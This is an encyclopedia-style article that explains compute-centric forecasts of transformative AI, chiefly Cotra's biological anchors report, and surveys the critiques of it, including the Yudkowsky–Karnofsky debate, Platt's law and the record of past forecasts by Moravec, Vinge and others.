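# Critiques of compute-centrism in forecasting transformative AI

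## How a compute-based forecast of transformative AI works

Compute-centrism is the practice of forecasting artificial intelligence by the amount of computation used to train it. Forecasters usually want to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A compute-centric model estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, projects how much a developer could afford in each coming year, and dates transformative AI to the first year in which the developer could afford enough.

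The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020; TAI is transformative AI). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated the required computation from biological quantities, or "anchors", such as the computation that a human brain performs or that evolution performed. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide from the AI research group Epoch AI, few people are likely to have read all of the report's 200-plus pages, but it had already informed work on AI governance.

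Critics dispute many of the report's numbers. Some also object to organising a forecast around compute, since ideas, data, hardware or elapsed time might instead determine when transformative AI arrives.

### Units and terms

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures the number of these operations per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. These totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and a system that took 10^35 would use twelve orders of magnitude more compute.

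The compute requirement is the training compute needed for transformative AI with the methods of a stated year. The year matters because methods improve, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less compute over time. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. For this input, Cotra relied on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best 2019 design matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, with about 44 times less compute.

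Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If better algorithms have halved the compute needed to reach a given capability since 2020, a training run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP. This lets a forecaster keep the compute requirement fixed at its 2020 level and count all later algorithmic progress as growth in the supply of effective compute.

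Compute appeals to forecasters partly because it is easy to count, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit. Epoch AI also points out that many successful neural network designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its data, compute or parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) increase, also support the focus on compute. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so Epoch AI suggests treating the forecast date for that route as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any route.

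### The requirement: six anchors

Cotra built a probability distribution over the compute requirement, assuming 2020 methods, by combining six hypotheses about which biological quantity is the right comparison.

The two simplest anchors count operations directly. The lifetime anchor is based on everything a human brain computes on the way to adulthood. Cotra estimated that the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s and that growing up takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years), which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the figure by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, largely because existing models learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3's training text, for instance, amounted to about a hundred lifetimes of reading.

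The evolution anchor is based on the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the earliest neurons. Cotra assumed that an average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds of evolution.

The three neural network anchors work differently. They take from biology only the speed at which a brain runs, and get the rest from machine learning:

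Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra centred *F* on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 if the model resembles current networks. *K* and α come from scaling laws and are used to convert the parameter count into a number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, that number grows almost in proportion to model size. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. Cotra was so unsure of *H* that she split the hypothesis into short, medium and long versions.

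The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
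| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra reduced the probability at the low end of every distribution. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if this had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have done so. She therefore gave zero probability to values below 10^23 and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's,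 and very little from the others.

The weights are judgements. Cotra called them "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person", and thought 25% would also be defensible for the last row, where she put 10%. Some summaries differ from the report. Epoch AI's gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, and others count five anchors instead of the report's six.

### The supply: spending, prices and algorithms

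Three trends determine how much effective compute a developer can use in a given year. The values below are Cotra's best guesses, as Epoch AI reports them.

- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of a unit of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after six orders of magnitude of improvement.
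- Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor.

Cotra deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than the evidence suggested. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of about 16 months. She used a longer one because their benchmark was narrow and researchers could optimise for it directly, while nobody can yet measure, let alone optimise, the compute needed to train a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes her admission that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

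The last step puts the requirement and the supply together. Write *S*(*t*) for spending in year *t*, *D*(*t*) for FLOP per dollar, and *A*(*t*) for the algorithmic gain since 2020. Effective compute is then

*E*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *D*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)

and the model's output for year *t* is the probability that the 2020 requirement is no greater than *E*(*t*). Because the requirement is a distribution, the result is a curve that climbs as the supply line passes one anchor after another. It can never climb above 90%, since Cotra assumed that no transformative AI arrives this century if the requirement exceeds every anchor.

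Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The curve reaches 50% in 2052, but Cotra rounded her stated median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Astral Codex Ten uses 2053 for essentially the same forecast. Cotra's scenarios differ from one another much more than these years do. For 2036, *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive estimates as 2%, 18% and 45%.

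In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, Cotra described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". She thought the model probably overstated the chance that transformative AI would arrive very early, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of arrival late in the century, because by then researchers may have found routes that don't involve scaling up 2020 methods.

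### A worked example

A single requirement and a constant growth rate are enough to show the mechanism. The numbers here are an illustration and not Cotra's forecast. Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, a little above the median of her most heavily weighted anchor. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 is 10^23 FLOP, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which is the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the forecasts of this period. A 3.6-fold increase is 0.556 orders of magnitude, because log₁₀ 3.6 = 0.556. So:

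Years to crossing = (35 − 23) / 0.556 ≈ 22

The lines cross in about 2042.

At this growth rate, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the forecast date by only 1.8 years. The lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 would be reached after nine years and the evolution anchor's 10^41 after about 32, so a ten-trillion-fold difference in the requirement changes the date by 23 years. Exponential growth reduces the effect of uncertainty about the requirement, but not of uncertainty about the growth rate itself. The three trends listed above, taken at face value, combine to give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same gap takes 31 years to close. This is close to Cotra's published median, though partly by luck, since her actual model includes the early burst of spending and the ceilings. A later section covers what happened when an analyst reran such a model with measured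 growth rates.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, people do the research, and the trends in prices and algorithms continue at a set pace however capable AI becomes. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version that adds AI's own contribution. As effective compute grows, AI systems can take over more research and development, including the design of better algorithms and chips. This speeds up that work, which makes effective compute grow faster and lets the next systems take over still more. Effective compute therefore grows at an increasing rate as it approaches the requirement.

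If the number of orders of magnitude gained per year in the example above doubles once half the gap has closed, the first six orders still take about 11 years, but the remaining six take five and a half. The gap then closes in about 2036 instead of 2042. Davidson's model is far more detailed. According to Astral Codex Ten, it moved the median date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, the term used there) from 2053 to 2043. Davidson still expresses the requirement as an amount of compute, so an objection to dating AI by compute applies to this framework as well as to Cotra's.

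### The objections

The main critiques are these:

- Forecasters have been placing human-level AI a few decades ahead for generations, and a median 30 years out may owe more to that habit than to any calculation.
- Brains and computers work so differently that the computation in one may be no guide to the requirement for the other.
- The date may simply restate the inputs, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued in calling Cotra's model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law (the long-running exponential improvement in chips) continues.
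- A paradigm shift, a change of method large enough that the old requirement no longer applies, could make the calculation irrelevant, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expected to happen.
- One FLOP is not worth the same as another, because chips differ in memory, numerical precision and how much of their speed a training run can use.
- Suitable training data may run out before compute does.
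- Some steps in research and training must follow one another, and extra hardware cannot shorten the time they take in sequence.
- Compute may have tracked progress only because money, talent and data grew alongside it.
- Current methods may lack some idea that no amount of scale will supply.

Defenders reply that general methods given more compute have repeatedly beaten cleverer methods given less (the "bitter lesson"). They also argue that performance has so far improved predictably with scale, and that compute can stand in for everything else people invest in AI.

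The model can accommodate some of these objections. In a comment on Cotra's announcement of her draft, one reviewer argued that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the model by putting much more probability on high requirements and replacing the algorithmic trend with a trend in data gathering. This approach works for any obstacle that can be restated as extra FLOP, but not for elapsed time, which more hardware can't make up for. The model also handles missing ideas poorly, because they enter mainly through the 10% probability that Cotra assigned, as a guess, to requirements beyond every anchor.

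The evidence on these questions includes the record of past forecasts, arguments from first principles, retraining experiments, engineering measurements, fitted scaling laws, economic estimates and the behaviour of frontier systems. The following sections are arranged by kind of evidence because different kinds support different conclusions. For example, a sensitivity analysis can identify which input changes the forecast date most, but finding the right value for that input requires measurement.

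## The record of past forecasts and the "always decades away" pattern

Since the 1970s, researchers have used trends in computer power to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Some critics think that a long run of forecasts putting it thirty years away, including Cotra's, discredits the method. Testing that argument requires checking the original forecasts, because they are not always repeated accurately.

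### What the forecasters predicted

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made some of the earliest detailed forecasts of this kind. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system he could most easily compare with a computer program. According to his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about 10^9 instructions per second. In *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled this up to the whole brain by counting neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

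In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that machines would reach human equivalence in forty years, or about 2028. The book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time, has robots with human intelligence becoming common "within fifty years". Yet Moravec is often said to have predicted strong AI for about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents him this way in an imagined dialogue between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters. The 2010 date was for expensive hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. When readers pointed out that Moravec's 1998 essay also gave later dates, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument after ten more years had made the early date look less likely, but the forty-year figure was already in the 1988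 book.

The hardware forecast did well. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at over 10^13 operations per second and cost about $6 million. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) mentions this machine in a short history of Moravec's own forecasts and adds that robotics researchers had no access to computers of that class.

Moravec's forecast dates moved later by decades. In 1974 he thought 10^12 operations per second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply them in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such effort was in sight, and he expected a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on the supercomputer too and was waiting for cheap computers, which put the date at 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the required computing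 power tenfold, but prices had started falling faster, so he kept 2030 as the date for the hardware. His *Rise of the Robots* (1999) gives 2040 for a machine with human intellectual abilities. He postponed the early dates mostly because he had overestimated what anyone would spend on AI.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the body he wrote, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s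 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 forecast also gave a date for hardware. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He extended the curve to 2049, when such a computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would continue at its old pace once machines could do the research. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would maintain that pace.

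Yudkowsky has a failed forecast of his own. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | 35 |
| 1988 | Moravec | Human equivalence in machines | About 2028 | 40 |
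| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Self-improving AI | 2020 | 21 |
| 1999 | Moravec | Machine with human intellect | 2040 | 41 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | 2023 | 22 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 | 30 |

Of the forecasts in the table that give a date for AI itself, only Good's and Yudkowsky's have clearly passed their dates. The date Moravec gave in 1988 and the end of Vinge's range are still a few years off. So when Yudkowsky writes that the trick of biological forecasting has "never worked", he is relying heavily on the 2010 date, which Moravec gave for a supercomputer.

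### Platt's law and the charge of tuning

Platt's law is the claim that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years ahead. It is named after the writer Charles Platt, and Yudkowsky traces it to a parenthesis in Vinge's article. According to Vinge, Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for the last thirty years. Platt's remark was about how long people had been making such predictions, but Yudkowsky made it into a rule about how far ahead they put strong AI.

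He then applied the rule to Cotra. In the dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy points out that the model already allows for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's character replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model land so exactly on thirty years. The accusation is that a forecaster who has to choose several uncertain inputs will unintentionally settle on values whose combined result sounds reasonable. That result is a few decades, because ten years sounds reckless and a century sounds complacent.

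Several inputs to Cotra's model were judgement calls, so they could have been adjusted to reach a preferred date, but that doesn't establish that anyone did so. It's unclear how much weight Yudkowsky meant the remark to carry. He wrote it as a jibe and had the Open Philanthropy character object to it. One reader of the essay took the law to be central, since it would be harder to blame bias if typical forecasts were ten or sixty years out. Another thought the essay's main arguments would hold without it.

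The dialogue also contains a way to test the charge. The Open Philanthropy character claims that the same method would still have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. The predicted date should stay roughly fixed if a method tracks something real, but recede by about a year each year if forecasters are picking whatever sounds reasonable.

### Testing the law

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has compiled a dataset of past predictions. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, plotted the predicted arrival dates against the year of each prediction and added the line implied by Platt's law, under which the arrival date is always thirty years after the forecast. Judging by eye, he thought the line fit well enough for a half-joking law.

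Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He thought a trendline fitted to the points would lie well away from Platt's line and would have put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years out. Barnett ran an ordinary least-squares regression and found that Karnofsky was right. But because this kind of regression minimises squared errors, a few people who expect AI in several centuries can shift the line a long way. Barnett therefore removed every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary. The remaining points fitted Platt's law tolerably, with a median forecast 25 years ahead.

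Neither result settles much. Removing distant dates is bound to shorten the typical interval, and the cutoff is uneven because it allows a forecaster in 1960 to look 140 years ahead but one in 2010 only 90. A median of 25 years also does not show whether the interval stayed the same over time, which is the more important part of the law. The collection also has few predictions from before the mid-1990s.

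Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar cluster in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictions they examined placed AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. This similarity is probably the best evidence for the suspicion behind Platt's law, since knowledge of the field should visibly affect the dates.

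Surveys that repeat the same question are a cleaner test of whether the interval between a forecast and its predicted date stays constant. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have asked researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by about 2061, 45 years ahead. The 2022 survey gave 2060, and the 2023 survey gave 2047, only 24 years ahead. The interval shrank by 21 years between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Seven of those years were the time that had passed, and the other 14 came from researchers giving earlier dates.

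However, the wording of the question matters greatly. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, and the 50% date for that question was 2116, 93 years ahead. The two questions describe nearly the same state of the world, so respondents who give dates decades apart probably have no firm date in mind. This supports the worry that forecasts reflect what sounds reasonable, but it contradicts the idea that the reasonable-sounding answer is always thirty years.

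By 2026 the interval had shortened further. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes a debate mostly about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and calls Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer plausible. This is one commentator's account, not a survey, but it fits the trend toward shorter intervals. Platt's law no longer holds as a claim about a fixed thirty-year interval. That doesn't show the newer forecasts are right, because excitement about recent systems could pull dates forward just as convention once held them back.

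### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky conceded that a weaker form of the complaint would have been reasonable, because Cotra's forecast did fall in the same range of "a few decades" that people had long given. He answered that the range may have been right all along. If an event really is a few decades away, people will repeatedly forecast that it is a few decades away, and the early forecasts will look foolish until it happens.

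He also denied that the model forces anyone to forecast thirty years. His own median was about 2060, forty years after the report, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. This is a fair answer to the claim that the calculation automatically yields thirty years, but a weaker answer to the charge of tuning, because such a wide spread of conclusions from one report suggests that they depend heavily on the reader's other beliefs.

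Karnofsky's stronger argument is that an old forecast should be compared with what most people would have believed at the time. He took Moravec's 1988 prediction to be 2010–2020, when most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. If transformative AI arrives in 2060, Moravec was off by 40 to 50 years, which Karnofsky still found impressive for a technology that nobody in 1988 had a plan for building. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, the range he thought Yudkowsky's views implied, the forecast was better still. With the forty-year figure that Moravec actually gave, the error is 32 years in the first case and at most 12 in the second.

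The weakness of this argument is that it grades an old forecast against an event that hasn't happened. It gives someone who expects transformative AI in 2150, or never, no reason to credit Moravec. But it works against Yudkowsky, because he accepted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. He can't easily hold both that AI is coming soon and that people who said "a few decades" in 1988 were badly wrong about the date. He says instead that they were right by luck, because he thinks a bad method with wide enough ranges will sometimes include the right answer. Karnofsky himself didn't claim that Moravec's success would prove Cotra's model correct.

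### What a shared track record can show

Past forecasts give good reason to distrust precise dates. The clustering of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found and the effect of survey wording both suggest that social convention and framing shape the dates forecasters give. When a new forecast falls in the usual range, every input that its maker could have set differently deserves extra scrutiny.

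The record is much weaker evidence that compute-based forecasting in particular has failed. The cases are few and not independent. Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Counting each forecast as a separate failure would count much of the same reasoning several times.

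A history of premature forecasts also does not imply that AI is far off. Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at timing new technologies in both directions. He points out that two years before the first powered flight and the first nuclear weapon, some people expected each to take another fifty years. He expects someone to still be publishing a thirty-year forecast two years before AGI arrives.

A missed date doesn't show which step of the forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec's projection of available computing power was about right, so any error in his forecast must come largely from the other two factors. Later forecasters tried to correct the estimate of how much computing power researchers would need. In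 about 2006 someone online replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to evolve one, which Yudkowsky recalls as roughly 10^43 operations. Cotra gave most of her weight to the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network.

Yudkowsky thinks these three forecasts make the same mistake, because each takes a quantity from biology and assumes that AI will need something comparable. A defender of Cotra can reply that Moravec left out the compute needed for training and Cotra included it, which is how a method normally improves. Yudkowsky agrees that earlier failures justify only "defeasible skepticism" towards a corrected argument. To reject Cotra's correction, he needs a separate reason to think that brains and computers use computation too differently for the comparison to be informative.

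## Whether the brain's use of compute is evidence about AI's

Yudkowsky's main objection to Cotra's model is that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is almost no evidence of how much an AI developer will need. Karnofsky thinks it is useful evidence if forecasters treat it as a limit rather than a best guess. Both argue mostly from first principles, so they disagree mainly about which inferences are valid.

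### Three factors and one graph

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the date of AGI depends on three factors. Write *C*(*t*) for the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) for what researchers know about building minds, and *R*(*K*) for the compute that AGI requires given knowledge *K*. AGI then becomes possible in the first year when

*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

*C* rises over time, and *R* falls as researchers learn more efficient methods, so the two lines should cross at some point. Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will arrive eventually. But predicting when the lines will cross requires all three factors, and only *C*(*t*) has a usable graph. Knowledge has no unit and only poor proxies, such as the number of papers published, and nobody knows the shape of *R*.

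Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it couldn't be used to date the disaster, because nobody knows today's minimum. A forecaster could guess that the minimum is 200, note that the smartest people have an IQ of about 190, and conclude that the danger begins in 15 years, but that figure would come entirely from the guess. Yudkowsky thinks averaging several such guesses wouldn't help, because none of them has any connection to the real minimum.

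Cotra's model includes all three factors. The anchors are estimates of *R* for 2020 methods, and the halving time for algorithmic progress represents growing knowledge. Yudkowsky objects that these estimates describe a method developers won't use. He expects them to find an approach that uses computation differently, whereas the model assumes that the compute required by the 2020 approach falls steadily. He also challenged Cotra's defenders to test that assumption on past systems, which calls for retraining experiments.

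A defender might answer that rough guesses often combine into a decent estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an essay that sides with Yudkowsky, explains when this works. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically off by √5 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a bit less than fivefold. But a single wildly wrong guess makes the product badly wrong, even if the other four are good.

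The dispute is therefore about whether biology constrains *R* at all. If it constrains *R* even to within a few orders of magnitude, the error in the date is at most several years, because compute grows exponentially, but without any constraint the calculation has no starting point.

### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky rejects the inference that AI will need about as many operations as the brain uses. He concludes that this form of argument is invalid for any resource because it "Proves Too Much", meaning that it would justify absurd conclusions as easily as sensible ones. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will too, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

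Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use computation in completely different ways, just as they do energy. He says people notice the mismatch only for energy because they know that neurons use it to pump ions across membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. They don't know how the brain turns operations into thought, or how the first AGI will. He thinks that if learning almost any detail about these two mechanisms would make the compute comparison look worse, forecasters should already give it little weight.

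Yudkowsky also gives reasons to expect AI to use compute differently from the brain. Chips can run long sequences of steps, while brains must rely on working in parallel, and transistors are more precise than synapses. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. One commenter called this figure almost certainly wrong. Another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant because what matters is how many operations a piece of thinking takes. That distinction weakens Yudkowsky's own use of the figure, because he offered wasted energy as a sign that the brain's software is also wasteful.

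Karnofsky's reply is that compute has a record that watts lack. He would take a power-based forecast seriously if several things were true:

- Forecasters could measure the power that goes into useful computation and exclude the waste.
- AI performance improved systematically as this power increased.
- AI systems were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
- They were also just starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which nobody had managed to program with explicit rules.
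- AI had shown roughly insect-like abilities when it used roughly as much power as an insect.
- No better measure was available.

He thinks computation is a better measure than power, since extra power would mainly be used to do more computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which is a software problem, than its use of power, which is a hardware problem.

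This answers the 20-watt argument in its general form. One resource comparison can be informative even if another isn't, and a resource that predicts performance in existing AI systems is better evidence than one that doesn't. But a correlation between compute and performance shows only that more compute helps, not that a machine with as much compute as a brain would be as capable as one. Showing that requires comparing animals and machines at similar levels of compute, as in Karnofsky's insect condition.

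Yudkowsky uses the same kind of test to reach the opposite conclusion. In the 1988 part of his dialogue, Moravec argues that evolution is a blind designer, so human engineers should need no more than about as much computation as evolution did. Yudkowsky replies that supercomputers should then already match spiders' vision and agility. He and Karnofsky are discussing machines more than thirty years apart, so both could be right. If they are, the compute needed to match a small animal depends on what engineers know, as the three-factor argument implies.

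### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky's other reply, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concerns what the estimate is for. He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and so point to a particular value, while Cotra's leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He concedes that it "acts as if" developers will create transformative AI through brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, which he thinks unlikely. It also "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker, which he thinks is probably false. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and broaden gradually until some combination of them automates enough research to be transformative.

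Karnofsky still values the model as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If the brute-force route would work, the cheapest route can't cost more, because brute force is one of the options. So by the time a developer can afford brute force, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. A new paradigm could bring the date forward, but this is consistent with an upper bound, so Karnofsky thinks much of Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't count against the model when it is used this way.

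He combines the bound with informal judgement to get the following probabilities.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he finds reasonable | What Cotra's model projects as affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% | Enough compute in some plausible scenarios |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | Training models ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% | As many computations as all animals in history |

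These numbers don't come directly from the model. Karnofsky started by saying he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. He usually translates that into 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks claims like this carry a burden of proof. He also relied on his view that forty years, about the time between the Apple IIe and his essay, gave researchers a good chance to solve problems that compute alone doesn't. He could sympathise with anyone whose estimate was between 25% and 75%.

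Cotra read her output as a rough central estimate rather than purely as a bound, because she saw distortions in both directions. Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were somewhat low. A central estimate requires the errors in each direction to be about the same size, which is much harder to establish than a bound.

### Does the bound hold?

The bound fails if the brute-force route doesn't work. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that it wouldn't, and guessed that the GPT architecture, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that architecture, though not necessarily identical, was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation.

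Developers have since built systems well beyond GPT-4, but not by scaling that design alone. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes a large part of the recent acceleration to test-time compute, the computation used when a trained model answers. The later systems are evidence against a general halt in progress near GPT-4's level, but they can't show how far the 2021 recipe would have gone by itself.

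A commenter raised a related problem with the neural network anchors, which get 65% of the weight in Cotra's forecast. If researchers usually find a method as good as biology's soon after they have as much compute as biology used, then biology's compute would set an upper limit on the compute needed. But it wouldn't follow that a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms, which these anchors assume, would perform like a brain.

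The bound on the date also holds only if everything else is ready when the compute becomes affordable. Karnofsky admits that developers must hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system an enormous number of attempts at the key task, which might be prohibitively difficult. He expects strong incentives and several decades of work to overcome such obstacles. That is plausible, but the bound then depends on research progress as well as affordable compute.

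The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue points out a tension in his position. If the brute-force route would work and better methods will make it unnecessary, Cotra's date is both a soft upper bound and predictably too late. But if the route might fail, or cost far more than she estimated, her date is neither a good upper bound nor predictably too late. Yudkowsky's character concedes "some justice" in this and separates his two complaints. He thinks Cotra's calculation, by its own logic, would provide very little information about the date. He also expects AGI earlier than she does, but that expectation comes from his own view of AI, and accepting the first complaint gives no reason to share it.

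### Evolution as an upper bound

Evolution is the best candidate for a biological bound because it produced human intelligence. The disputed estimates are the 10^43 operations that Yudkowsky recalls from about 2006 and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

Yudkowsky considered the earlier figure absurdly high at the time, although he hadn't foreseen gradient descent, which now trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error. He reasoned that someone would rerun evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, so almost anything researchers learned would reduce the computation needed. He concluded that the figure was much more likely to be too high than too low, and that using it as a median was a mistake. Karnofsky agrees that people can reasonably reject it as a median, but he finds it hard to see how it could be irrelevant, since humans can probably use computation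 at least as intelligently as evolution did.

The two nearly agree on this point, because an upper bound should be predictably too high. Yudkowsky even suggests how people who insist on biological anchors could use two of them. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have needed 10^43 operations to evolve an intelligent program. Gradient descent lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation of a single brain, and later discoveries should lower it further. He offers this only as a slightly better version of a bad method, and advises against using it to pick a date.

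In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, readers argued over whether evolution and human research are similar enough for the compute used by evolution to bound what research will need. One described them as different paths through the space of possible designs. This commenter argued that if the paths may not lead to the same region, the length of one can't predict the length of the other, and anyone who uses biological anchors has to show a connection. Another answered that the paths are connected because researchers study brains, and that if they fully reverse-engineered one, they would reach evolution's endpoint whatever route they took. Karnofsky replied that a difference between the two processes doesn't refute the guess that research will need no more compute than evolution did, though he acknowledged that the argument involves a lot of guesswork.

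Karnofsky is right that the two processes needn't be alike for a bound to hold, but researchers would still need a search they could actually run. Lin, in *Biological Anchors External Review*, points out that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that a computer could search efficiently and that contains something capable of scaling to AGI. Without such a space, a developer with as much compute as evolution used might still be unable to produce general intelligence.

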